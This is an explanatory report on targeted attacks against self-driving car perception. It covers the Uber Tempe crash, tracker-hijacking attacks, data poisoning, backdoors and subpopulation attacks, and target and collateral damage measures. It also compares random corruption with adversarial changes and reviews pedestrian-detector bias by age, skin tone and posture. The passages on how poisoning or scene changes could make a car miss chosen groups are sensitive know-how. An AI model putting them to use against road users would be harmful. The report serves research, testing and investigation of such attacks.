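# Targeted attacks on self-driving perception: can a car be made to fail for chosen people or places?

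## What does a self-driving car see, and what is a targeted attack on it?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose computer does some or all of the steering, accelerating and braking. The computer relies on a perception system to track what is around the car. In this system, cameras, radar and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses) send data to trained models, which turn it into a list of objects, lanes and signs. People can deliberately cause these models to make mistakes. In this report, such an attack is targeted when it makes the car fail for a chosen kind of road user, group of people or place, while the car otherwise drives normally.

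*SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on the security of driving AI, describes the usual design as a chain of modules. Perception finds objects, localisation works out where the car is, prediction estimates where other road users will go next, and planning picks a path. Some developers instead train a single "end-to-end" model that goes straight from sensor data to driving commands, though in 2022 Shen and colleagues knew of such designs only as demonstrations.

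### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

A fatal accident that involved no attacker left an unusually detailed public record of how this chain handled a pedestrian. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the output of each stage.

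The car carried one LiDAR unit, eight radars and eleven cameras. Its software combined their data and classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Radar detected the woman early, 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and switched between the two several times before changing to bicycle, back to unknown, and then to bicycle again.

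The changing labels then caused errors in path prediction. The software predicted an object's path from its type and past positions, but discarded those positions every time the type changed. With no history to use, it treated the woman as stationary after each change. When a label held for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms and relied on the human operator, who had been looking down at her phone. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

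According to the NTSB, the system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², with deceleration building up at no more than 5 m/s³. These limits imply that a stop from 45 mph takes a little over 40 metres, which the car would cover in about two seconds at that speed. So for more than three seconds after first detection, a correct label would have left room to stop. A tracker that kept the woman's history despite the wrong labels might have worked just as well. In the last two seconds, the car could not have stopped within those limits, though braking would still have made the impact less severe. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake even when that could only reduce the severity of a crash.

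Tracking is where most small errors disappear. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, worked through commonly recommended settings for a camera running at 30 frames a second. The tracker opens a new track after about 6 frames of steady detection and drops an existing one after about 60 frames without any. An attacker who merely hides a tracked object from the detector must then succeed for two seconds without a break. Jia and colleagues put the success rate this requires at over 98%, more than any attack they knew of had reached. (If frames were independent, 98% per frame would get through 60 in a row only about 30% of the time.)

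Frames are not independent, though. A detector that misses a person because of how they look will probably miss them in the next frame too. The 60-frame grace period helps only an object that already has a track, and a person never gets one unless the detector finds them in 6 consecutive frames. Tracking therefore seems to protect well against intermittent misses but poorly against the consistent misses that a targeted attacker wants.

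A tracker can also preserve a detector's error. Jia and colleagues made the detector report an object slightly away from its true position, which gave the object's track a false velocity. The tracker then kept moving the object the wrong way after the detector had recovered. On 20 recorded driving clips, the attack needed two or three altered frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time. Because they altered recorded video, the result is more about the logic of tracking than about what would happen on a road.

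Sometimes a car cannot detect a person until very late. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who had stepped out from behind an SUV near a school in Santa Monica. The company reported minor injuries, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Waymo's statement in Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) says the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is right, the perception system worked, but the car had too little road left to stop. An attack that delays detection by half a second can therefore matter as much as one that prevents it when the person is close, but may not matter at all when the person is far away.

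### Four ways in, and the access each needs

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2024) sorts attackers by what they can change: the scene, a sensor, the data inside the car's computer, or the model.

Changing the scene means adding or altering something on or near the road so that a working sensor produces misleading data. The attacker needs no access to the car, but usually needs the model, or one very like it, to work out beforehand what will mislead it. Most of the attacks in the taxonomy assume full knowledge of the model's internals, which security researchers call a white-box setting. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues therefore doubt that many of these attacks are realistic unless a model leaks or the attacker has a close substitute.

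An attacker can disturb a sensor by directing light, radio signals or sound at it, so that it records things that are not there or misses real ones. The attacker needs suitable equipment within range of the car, and several published attacks also required detailed knowledge of the sensor. To alter data inside the computer, an attacker needs access to its software, for example through malware that rewrites a camera image or an object list as it passes between modules.

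An attacker can corrupt the training data or the model before the car drives, but researchers disagree about how much access this takes. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues assume a break-in at the developer or a dishonest employee, and rank this kind of attack as the hardest to mount. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, assume an outsider who sees neither the training set nor the finished model's parameters, and who leaves bad examples where the developer will collect them. Which assumption fits a car maker depends on how much of its training data comes from outside its own fleet.

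Scene changes, sensor interference and tampering inside the computer are all evasion attacks, which change the input to a model that has already been trained. Data poisoning changes the training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular object, pattern or condition (the trigger) is present. It can also be used for a subpopulation attack, which makes the model fail on a natural subgroup of inputs without anyone adding a trigger. If that subgroup is a group of pedestrians, the failure can occur whenever one of them crosses the road, even if the attacker is no longer involved.

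### What an attacker can choose

An attacker may target a class of object, such as all pedestrians or all stop signs, or a group of people within a class, such as pedestrians of a certain age. The target may also be a single object, such as one parked lorry, or a place, such as one junction.

These choices differ in how the attack selects its targets. An object placed beside a road affects only cars on that road, so a scene attack is local without the model needing a rule for where to fail. It may, however, affect every vulnerable car that passes. A poisoned model is installed across the whole fleet, so it must itself contain the rule for when to fail. To target a class or a group of people, the rule can use appearance. Targeting a place is harder because an object detector normally receives pixels and no map coordinates. The detector would have to recognise the place by its appearance, or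 the attack would have to enter through the part of the system that tracks the car's location.

In this report, "region" means a place on the map, and "image region" means part of an image, which is what computer vision papers mostly mean by "region". "Population" has its statistical sense of everything the model might encounter, not only people, and a subpopulation is some part of that. Jagielski and colleagues define a subpopulation as a set of inputs that are close together by some measure of distance. The measure can be based on human annotations such as age or car colour, in which case members of the group are at distance zero from each other. It can also be similarity in the model's internal representation, in which case the group may have no everyday name.

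"Targeted" also has more than one meaning. Poisoning researchers often reserve it for attacks on a few specific test inputs. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues use it for attacks that aim at a particular wrong output to produce a particular failure of the car, no matter who is harmed. An attack that makes a car brake for no reason, wherever it is, would be targeted by their definition but not by the one used here.

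### Target damage and collateral damage

Jagielski and colleagues supply two measures that make the idea exact. Let $f$ be the normal model and $f'$ the model after the attack. Let $x$ be an input, $y$ the correct answer for it, and $F$ a filter that equals 1 for inputs in the chosen group and 0 for all others. Then

$$\text{target damage} = \Pr[f'(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=1]$$

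$$\text{collateral damage} = \Pr[f'(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0] - \Pr[f(x)\neq y \mid F(x)=0]$$

Each line is the error rate after the attack minus the error rate before it, the first line inside the group and the second outside it. A targeted attacker wants the first number high and the second near zero. Jagielski and colleagues wrote the formulas for poisoned classifiers, but they are easy to adapt to evasion attacks and object detectors. For an evasion attack, $f'(x)$ is the unchanged model's output on the altered input. For an object detector, the natural error rate to use is the miss rate, the share of real objects it fails to detect.

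Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector misses 5% of all objects, and that an attack raises the miss rate to 45% for cyclists and 5.1% for everything else. Target damage is 40 percentage points and collateral damage is 0.1 percentage points. If cyclists make up 2% of the objects in the test set, the overall miss rate rises from 5% to about 5.9%. Someone who looks only at the overall rate could easily blame the increase on an ordinary bad training run.

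The type of attack also depends on how many inputs the filter selects. The formulas describe an attack on a single object if the filter selects one input. If it selects every input, the attack simply makes the model worse, and no other inputs remain to count as collateral. Jagielski and colleagues place subpopulation attacks between these extremes, and point out that collateral damage stays low only if the group is separable from the rest of the data.

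For a backdoor, the target is the set of inputs that contain the trigger, and all inputs without it count as collateral. A good backdoor therefore does not change performance on a clean test set, even for the people it will later harm.

Both formulas measure a change, so the error rates before the attack should be reported with the damage figures. If an attack raises a detector's miss rate for one group from 30% to 40%, the target damage is only 10 points, yet members of that group are still worse off than those of a group whose miss rate rose 20 points, from 5% to 25%.

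### What researchers have mostly attacked

The taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues includes an attack only if it targets a trained model and someone has measured its effect on the whole vehicle. Their search ran to January 2024 and returned 9,748 papers, of which they kept 21. Eighteen concern cars and three concern drones. According to the taxonomy's citation lists, 13 papers study attacks on the perception module, 7 on end-to-end models and 1 on planning. Most of the experiments ran in simulators.

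The lists have ten papers under changes to the scene, two under sensor interference, six under tampering with the model's input from inside, and three under training-time attacks. One paper appears twice and one does not appear at all. Changes to the scene are also the most common type in the earlier survey by Shen and colleagues, which included attacks that nobody had tested on a whole vehicle. In that survey, 63.0% of the attacks change the physical scene, 27.8% go through a sensor, and 11.1% need access to the car's software or its development, and only one attack is a backdoor.

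Only one of the 21 papers, by Wang and colleagues, reports crashes into pedestrians, and those were simulated. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that pedestrians may be difficult to target effectively. That is possible, but the count includes only papers that reported such crashes. In other papers in the set, researchers tampered with pedestrian detection and recorded emergency braking instead. Researchers may also have found stop signs and leading cars more convenient to test.

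The gap is wider for selective failures. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues define poisoning as an attack that works through a trigger, which excludes subpopulation attacks. None of their 21 summaries describes a subpopulation attack or an attack that separates one group of people from another. Many of the attacks do work only at a particular spot, because the attacker put the object there.

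## How does a deliberate attack differ from random corruption?

Perception systems also miss people when nobody is attacking them. Sensor noise, motion blur, fog and snow degrade the data that reaches the models. This degradation is random corruption if nobody has tailored it to the model. An attacker chooses a change for its effect on the model, so even a small change can do a lot of harm.

### How researchers test for random corruption

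Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern for most later tests. They altered copies of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five strengths. The corruptions are types of noise, blur, weather and digital faults such as heavy compression. A model trains without these corruptions and then classifies the altered copies. Its score for each kind is its total error over the five strengths, divided by the total for AlexNet, an early deep network. The overall score is the average over all 15 kinds.

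Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruption score is scaled so that AlexNet gets 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 76.7, but it also made fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%). When Hendrycks and Dietterich counted only the extra error that corruption caused, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the method to object detectors and driving scenes. Later benchmarks added LiDAR. KITTI-C and nuScenes-C, two of the test sets in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026), cover 27 kinds of camera and LiDAR corruption at five strengths. The Robo3D benchmark has eight kinds of LiDAR corruption, including wet ground, missing laser beams and crosstalk between sensors, according to *Toward Robust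 LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026). Some of these collections are less varied than their size suggests. For example, Aher (2026), in *DRIVE-C*, made 600 corrupted driving clips from only 10 clean ones.

Detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR can now hold up fairly well on average against random corruption. In *DepthFusion* (2025), the mean average precision of one such detector, a score that penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 69.75 to 63.07 on nuScenes-C. Camera images alone seem to be harder. In *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), nearly all of the 61 object detectors failed on everyday photographs under a few realistic simulations of fog and motion blur. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) lists handling several changes at once among the problems still open after a competition with 143 teams.

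Even without an attacker, these average benchmark scores are a weak guide to danger, because they come from recorded data and a moving car can behave differently. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) tested 72 kinds of corruption on recordings and also injected corruption into the live sensor data of a Volkswagen on a 450-metre city street. Some camera corruptions that looked mild on recordings led to lane departures or collisions in live driving. Others badly lowered the scores on recordings but had little visible effect on the car.

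### Why a chosen change can be so small

Take the simplest possible model. It multiplies each of the $d$ numbers in an image $x$ by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score $w\cdot x$. It reports a pedestrian if the score is above some threshold. Adding a change $\delta$ to the image shifts the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \|w\|\,\|\delta\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the change and the weights. Now fix the length of the change at $r$. An attacker who knows the weights can point the change directly against them, which lowers the score by $r\|w\|$, the most that any change of that length can achieve.

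A random change is equally likely to point in any direction. Write it as $r$ times a vector $u$ of length 1. The squares of the $d$ coordinates of $u$ add up to 1, and no direction is special, so each square is $1/d$ on average. Since $\cos\theta$ is just the coordinate of $u$ along $w$, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Therefore

$$\text{random shift} \approx \frac{r\|w\|}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \text{chosen shift} = r\|w\|, \qquad \text{ratio} \approx \sqrt{d}$$

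Half of all random changes also push the score up, which makes the model more confident that the pedestrian is there.

A colour image of 1024 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, so $d$ is 1,572,864 and the ratio is about 1,250. Suppose brightness values run from 0 to 255 and all weights have the same magnitude. The attacker moves every value by one level, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so the small effects on the score all add up. If the directions are random instead, the effects mostly cancel, and the score typically moves about 1/1,250 as far. Random changes would need to be about 1,250 levels each to move the score as far as the attack does, but the scale has only 256 levels.

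Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put the same point as a probability. Let $\epsilon$ be the distance from an image to a flat decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer changes. A random change drawn from a ball of radius $R$ crosses the boundary with probability at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{\epsilon^2}{R^2}\right)^{d/2}$$

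For the image above, this probability is less than 1 in $10^{3400}$ for random changes up to ten times as long as the shortest successful attack, so no feasible amount of testing with random noise would find that error.

### How far this carries over to deep networks

The decision boundary of a deep network is curved, but Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ gap still holds, up to constant factors, if the boundary is flat enough near the image. They also calculated that an attacker who can change the image only along $m$ randomly chosen directions needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as an attacker with full control does. With 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10. Measurements on four image classifiers, with as few as 1% of the directions available, agreed with the formula to within about 10% on average.

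An attacker on a road also controls only part of what the camera records. The result suggests that partial control may be enough. The factor of 10 is at best a rough indication, though, because the changes an attacker can make with a sign or a patch of clothing are not a random set of directions.

Sutton and colleagues tested real networks that told pairs of German traffic signs apart. On about 77% of the test images, they found a small change that fooled the network. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. When the random changes were up to twice as large as the smallest known attack, at least one fooled the network on 0.36% of the images. That share rose to 5.1% at five times the size and 36% at ten times.

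The gap between chosen and random changes is real but smaller than the flat-boundary formula predicts. These images have 2,700 values each. At that size, the formula predicts that 2,000 random changes, each ten times as long as the chosen one, would produce at least one success on at most about 0.13% of images. The boundaries may bend towards the images, or the attack search may have missed errors that were even closer.

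*Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) points out that natural images may vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, so the number of pixels may also exaggerate the true dimension. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) argues that high resolution alone does not make a classifier easy to fool, because neighbouring pixels in a large image can be nearly identical. The figure of 1,250 therefore applies to pixel noise and a linear score, and is not a measurement of a driving system.

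Fog and snow, by contrast, change many neighbouring pixels together, so their effects need not cancel. *RESBev* (2026) gives scores for the same four models, which turn camera images into an overhead map of the road, under simulated snow and under an optimised attack. Each score is the percentage overlap between the predicted and true areas, averaged over three strengths of snow or attack.

| Model | Clean images | Snow | Optimised attack |
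|---|---|---|---|
| LSS | 33.0 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| SimpleBEV | 55.7 | 17.4 | 11.4 |
| GaussianLSS | 42.8 | 16.1 | 6.0 |
| BEVFormer | 46.7 | 28.1 | 17.6 |

Snow did between 64% and 94% as much damage as the attack. At the greatest strength, LSS scored lower under snow (4.8) than under attack (6.5). The strengths of snow and attack are on separate scales, so the table doesn't show which is worse. But enough random corruption can do as much harm as an attack.

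### Do noise errors and attack errors share a cause?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. Many researchers had found it surprising that such inputs exist so close to images that a model classifies correctly. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that the models' errors under ordinary noise already imply that these inputs exist.

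Their argument runs the linear calculation backwards. Add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in an image. The score then varies with standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the share $\mu$ of noisy copies that the model gets wrong fixes the distance $D$ from the clean image to the nearest error:

$$D = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, $D$ is 0.23. In a small image with 3,072 values, a typical noisy copy lies 5.54 away from the original. So a 1% error rate on noisy copies implies that there is an error more than 20 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

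Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several deep image classifiers, and most images fell close to the predicted line. Training on noisy images made the models somewhat harder to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced errors under noise. This is good evidence that errors under attack and errors under noise have a common cause, at least when the noise is independent for each pixel.

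Other findings are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Sutton and colleagues found that noise training greatly reduced accuracy and gave little protection against attacks. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used a controlled task in which they knew the true border between the classes. Ordinary errors lay close to that border, on images that people also find hard, but adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. But when they restricted attacks to realistic images, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Noise training had a similar effect, which supports Ford and colleagues.

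*SemSegBench & DetecBench* compares how whole models perform under corruption and under attack. Detectors that did better under corruption did no better under attack, although their worst-case scores under corruption were too low for a firm conclusion. Among 76 models for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel with a class such as road or person), the link between the two kinds of robustness was positive but weak, and it depended on how the attack measured the size of a change to the image.

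These results can all be true because Ford and colleagues studied how far one image is from its nearest error, while the benchmark tests whether the same models do best under blur, fog and attack. A model's distance to its errors could be predictable under pixel noise even if the model does badly in fog. Ford and colleagues also found that the relation was more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

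For testing, the link between errors under noise and vulnerability to attack is most useful as an easy way to catch false claims. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences that other researchers had already broken, and none had reduced errors under noise. A developer who claims to have made a detector harder to attack should therefore also be able to show that it makes fewer errors under noise.

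### Why passing a noise test guarantees so little

The error rate under random noise depends on how much of the space around an image consists of errors, but an attacker needs only the nearest one. By the formula above, cutting a linear model's error rate from 1% to one in a million moves its nearest error only from 0.23 to 0.48. The attacker then has to change the image about twice as much, although the error rate has fallen ten-thousand-fold.

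A linear model is also the favourable case. The theorem about normal distributions that Ford and colleagues used holds for any model, but it gives only an upper limit on the typical distance from a noisy image to an error, not a lower one. A tiny pocket of errors very close to an image would hardly affect the error rate under noise, and testing more noisy copies would only measure that rate more precisely.

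One of their examples comes close to this. A classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From that rate, the linear formula predicts an error at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack allowed to produce any wrong label succeeded at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

### What differs in practice

Random corruption is not aimed at anyone, but it can still affect some groups of road users more than others, as fog and darkness do. It can also be selective by design. The test software of Lambertenghi and colleagues can add noise to only the LiDAR points of moving objects, without any knowledge of the model under test. However, ordinary bad weather usually increases errors for most inputs, while a well-targeted attack causes few errors on inputs other than its target.

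Noise is different in every frame, so a pedestrian who disappears in one noisy frame will often be back in the next, and the tracker can fill in the missing frame. An object placed by an attacker, or a poisoned model, should produce much the same error whenever the same conditions return. Driving past the same spot again can therefore rule out passing noise, but not fog that hasn't lifted or a kind of scene that was rare in the training data.

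An average accuracy figure can hide the effects of random corruption as well as a targeted failure in a small group. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a model that plans a path from camera images and explains its choice in text, on 1,996 driving scenes. Under the heaviest noise, the average error of the path rose from 2.00 to 2.30 metres, but the planned path changed by more than 5 metres in 70.6% of the scenes. The 5-metre threshold combines the changes at all 64 points of the path and corresponds to about 0.6 metres per point. The average error hides much of this change because paths that improve offset paths that get worse.

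### Why an uneven pattern does not prove intent

A targeted attack would make a detector consistently miss far more people of one kind than of any other, but ordinary engineering can produce the same pattern.

In *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a method meant to harden LiDAR detectors raised scores under corruption in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. In the other, average precision for pedestrians fell from 4.19 to 3.87. A drop this small from a score this low may be chance. But an investigator who looked only at that detector and dataset would see a safety update that made detection worse only for pedestrians.

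Defensive training and image compression can also cause large drops in accuracy when nobody is attacking the model. Ford and colleagues found that training on adversarial examples, a standard defence, helped against noise and blur but lowered accuracy under the strongest contrast corruption from 85.7% to 55.3%. Another of their classifiers scored 57% on images with heavy noise but only 10% on the published copies of the same test, which JPEG compression had altered in ways that people can hardly see.

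An uneven pattern is stronger evidence of an attack when attacks are more common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers have poisoned one model in 10,000, and that a large gap between groups appears in 90% of poisoned models and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 models, about 500 unpoisoned ones would show the gap, so a model with the gap would have less than a 0.2% chance of being poisoned. If investigators already had reason to think that one model in ten was poisoned, say after a break-in at the developer, the same gap would raise the chance to about two in three.

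Most of the evidence for intent must therefore come from elsewhere, such as a suspicious object at the roadside, altered labels in the training data or records of who had access to the data. Retraining the model without the suspect data can show that those data caused the failure, but not that whoever supplied them meant harm, because careless labelling could have produced the same errors.

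## Do perception systems already fail some people and places more than others?

Pedestrian detectors miss some kinds of people more often than others even when nobody is attacking them. An attacker might exploit such a gap or hide a new failure behind it, so an investigator needs to know how large the gap normally is. Researchers measure it by running detectors on photographs in which annotators have labelled each pedestrian's age, gender, skin tone or posture, and comparing miss rates between groups. These audits test research detectors, not the software in production cars.

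### Children and adults

An early audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019), compared 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs from streets and other urban settings. Brandão labelled 589 pedestrians himself as male or female and as child or adult. Of the 33 methods, 27 missed children more often than adults, including the 24 best. On average, the miss rate for children was 1.3 times the rate for adults, or about 4 percentage points higher. (Brandão writes "0.04 percentage points", but his figures appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1.) The gap between women and men was about 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

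Only 7% of these pedestrians, about 41, were children, so a gap of 4 points amounts to fewer than two children. The age gap was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but the test measured whether the gap was consistent across methods, and every method was tested on the same children. The result is therefore little evidence of how the methods would perform on other children. The photographs also were not taken during driving, and only two of the methods were deep networks.

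*Unveiling the Blind Spots* (Li, Sarro and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger audit, which tested eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from cameras on cars. Four of the detectors look for many kinds of object, and four specialise in pedestrians. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian's age and gender, and a third person settled disagreements. The audit excluded anyone who was less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden. A pedestrian counted as detected if the overlap between the detector's box and the true box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered.

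Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, a gap of 20.14 points. The gap was significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. Results from four of the detectors show how much the apparent size of the problem depends on how it is stated.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap in points | Ratio |
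|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |

Faster R-CNN had the lowest miss rate for children of all eight detectors, but it was five times as likely to miss a child as an adult. A developer who replaced PRNet with Faster R-CNN would miss far fewer children but widen the gap between children and adults. Similarly, Brandão found that his best method had a large age gap but still detected more children than the next best method.

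Whether darkness widens the gap between children and adults also depends on how the gap is measured. Between day and night, the average miss rate rose from 41.25% to 63.20% for children and from 18.80% to 37.72% for adults, so the difference grew by 3 points while the ratio fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The night figures are also uncertain. The published percentages imply a sample of only 71 children, few enough that chance alone could move a single detector's miss rate by about 11 points in either direction.

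By day, the detectors missed nearly the same share of men (17.24%) and women (17.32%). At night they missed 33.20% of men and 36.57% of women, and the gap was significant for six of the eight detectors. The samples here were much larger, with more than 1,200 men and more than 1,200 women.

A 20-point gap between children and adults in a suspect detector is therefore ordinary. An investigator would learn more if the gap suddenly widened from one software version to the next.

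### The dispute over skin tone

Reports about skin tone contradict each other, partly because Li and colleagues changed their conclusion. The first version of their paper was titled *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (2023). The final version, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, reports miss rates of 30.15% for light-skinned and 29.71% for dark-skinned pedestrians, a 0.44-point difference that it describes as not significant. Its introduction still lists skin tone among the significant biases, apparently a leftover from the earlier version. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) cites the first version for the claim that detectors are more likely to miss people with darker skin, a result that the final version no longer reports.

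Despite the near-equal average, three of the four general detectors missed light-skinned people more often, with significant gaps of 2.2 to 3.9 points. Three of the four specialist detectors missed dark-skinned people slightly more often, but none of those gaps was significant. All the skin-tone figures come from one dataset, BDD100k, with labels for 2,724 light-skinned and 789 dark-skinned pedestrians.

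An older study, *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019), found a disadvantage for people with darker skin. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result as 2.8% lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light. Li and colleagues took their day and night labels for BDD100k from Wilson's team, so the two studies probably share many images. Both could still be right, because precision is the share of a detector's reports that are correct, and it can fall without the detector missing anyone.

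Pathiraja and colleagues found that the choice of test photographs can reverse which skin tones a detector finds more reliably. They ran DETR, a transformer-based detector, on FACET, a set of 32,000 photographs with skin-tone labels on a ten-step scale. DETR found people with lighter skin more reliably over the whole set, and again when every skin tone had an equal sample of 1,000 images. When they kept only photographs in which everyone had the same skin tone, DETR found people with darker skin more reliably, though with less confidence.

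The detector was the same in these tests, so the reversal must come from the choice of images. Photographs that contain only people of one skin tone may differ from the others in setting, crowding or distance. Pathiraja and colleagues therefore ran tests in CARLA, a driving simulator, where they could fill a town with copies of a single figure. Skin tone and gender made little difference there. But the simulator had only one figure per skin tone, and clothing covered everything except the face and hands.

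Together, these studies give no good reason to expect a gap in one particular direction. Any given car could still have a gap in either direction, since individual detectors did.

### Posture and partial views

Pedestrians can be grouped by pose, orientation and visibility as well as by demographics. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a dataset of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities, with 17 joint positions marked on each. They used these positions to determine automatically whether a person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent. The annotations also recorded which way the person faced and which joints were out of sight.

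The eight detectors tested missed an average of 22.5% of the pedestrians, counting only detections with a confidence of at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in a walking stance, and 4.9 points higher for straight arms than for bent ones. For people seen from the side, as someone crossing in front of a car usually is, it was 3.0 points higher than for those facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for those facing away.

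Hidden joints had a larger effect. The miss rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average when an ankle, knee or hip was hidden, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for part of the head. On streets, parked cars and other low obstacles often hide the lower body and leave the head visible.

These gaps also depend on the confidence threshold, which is the minimum score a detection needs for the system to accept it. With YOLOv12-X, a general detector, the gap between the two leg positions was 4.6 points when the system accepted every detection and 15.7 points when the threshold was 0.75. A developer who raises the threshold to avoid false alarms can therefore widen a gap between groups without retraining the detector.

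### Do detectors fail more in unfamiliar places?

The audit by Li and colleagues contains some indirect evidence about places. One of its four datasets, BDD100k, comes from American cities, and the other three come from Europe. Three of its four specialist detectors were ALFNet, CSP and MGAN. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used versions of these three that had been trained on CityPersons, one of the European datasets. If Li and colleagues used the same versions, which seems likely, the three detectors had not been trained on American cities like those in BDD100k.

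| Average miss rate by day | Adults, all four datasets | Pedestrians with a skin-tone label, BDD100k only |
|---|---|---|
| Four general detectors | 8% | about 5% |
| Four specialist detectors | 29% | about 49% |

The labelled pedestrians in BDD100k were, if anything, slightly easier for the general detectors, which usually learn from varied everyday photographs, but the specialist detectors missed about half of them. This pattern is easier to explain if the images were unfamiliar to the specialist detectors than if they were difficult for any detector.

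It is less clear how much of the loss is due to the place itself. Streets and clothing differ between continents, but cameras also differ between datasets, and a new camera can make a detector less accurate even in a city it was trained on. Even so, a company that moves its fleet to a new country could see its detectors fail sharply only in that country.

### Why the gaps arise

The most likely cause of the age gap is that children appear smaller in the image, which gives the detector fewer pixels to work with. Li and colleagues found that children and undetected pedestrians both tended to have small bounding boxes, none more than 400 pixels tall. But they did not compare children with adults of the same height in the image, so their finding does not establish that size causes the gap. Simulations by Pathiraja and colleagues provide better evidence. The detector did worse on small bodies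 overall, but its confidence in them was no lower when they were close to the car and so appeared larger.

If that holds on real roads, the age gap should shrink as a car approaches, but to prevent a collision it must close while the car still has time to brake. However, Brandão had still found a gap when he restricted his test to people near the camera. He suggests that posture may contribute, since children run, sit and bend down more than adults do.

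People's size in the image does not explain the posture gaps. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues repeated their analysis on people who appeared more than 110 pixels tall, every gap remained in the same direction, and most became slightly larger.

Another possible cause is a shortage of children in the training data. Children made up 3% of the pedestrians with an age label in Li and colleagues' images, and Brandão points out that children are often in school when researchers collect street photographs. To check whether this imbalance affected their results, Li and colleagues discarded up to 80% of the adults from their test set, and the gap hardly changed (for Faster R-CNN, from 20.82 to 20.77 points). This shows that the comparison was sound, but they did not test whether training the detectors on more children would help.

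Being rare in a dataset does not always make a group more likely to be missed. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' images, people with straight arms were three times as common as people with bent arms, yet the detectors missed the straight-armed people more often. Extra training on pedestrians had mixed effects. At the strictest confidence threshold, it narrowed the gap between leg positions from 12.6 to 6.8 points for YOLOv12-S, a smaller general detector, but widened the gap between side and rear views from 7.7 to 11.5 points.

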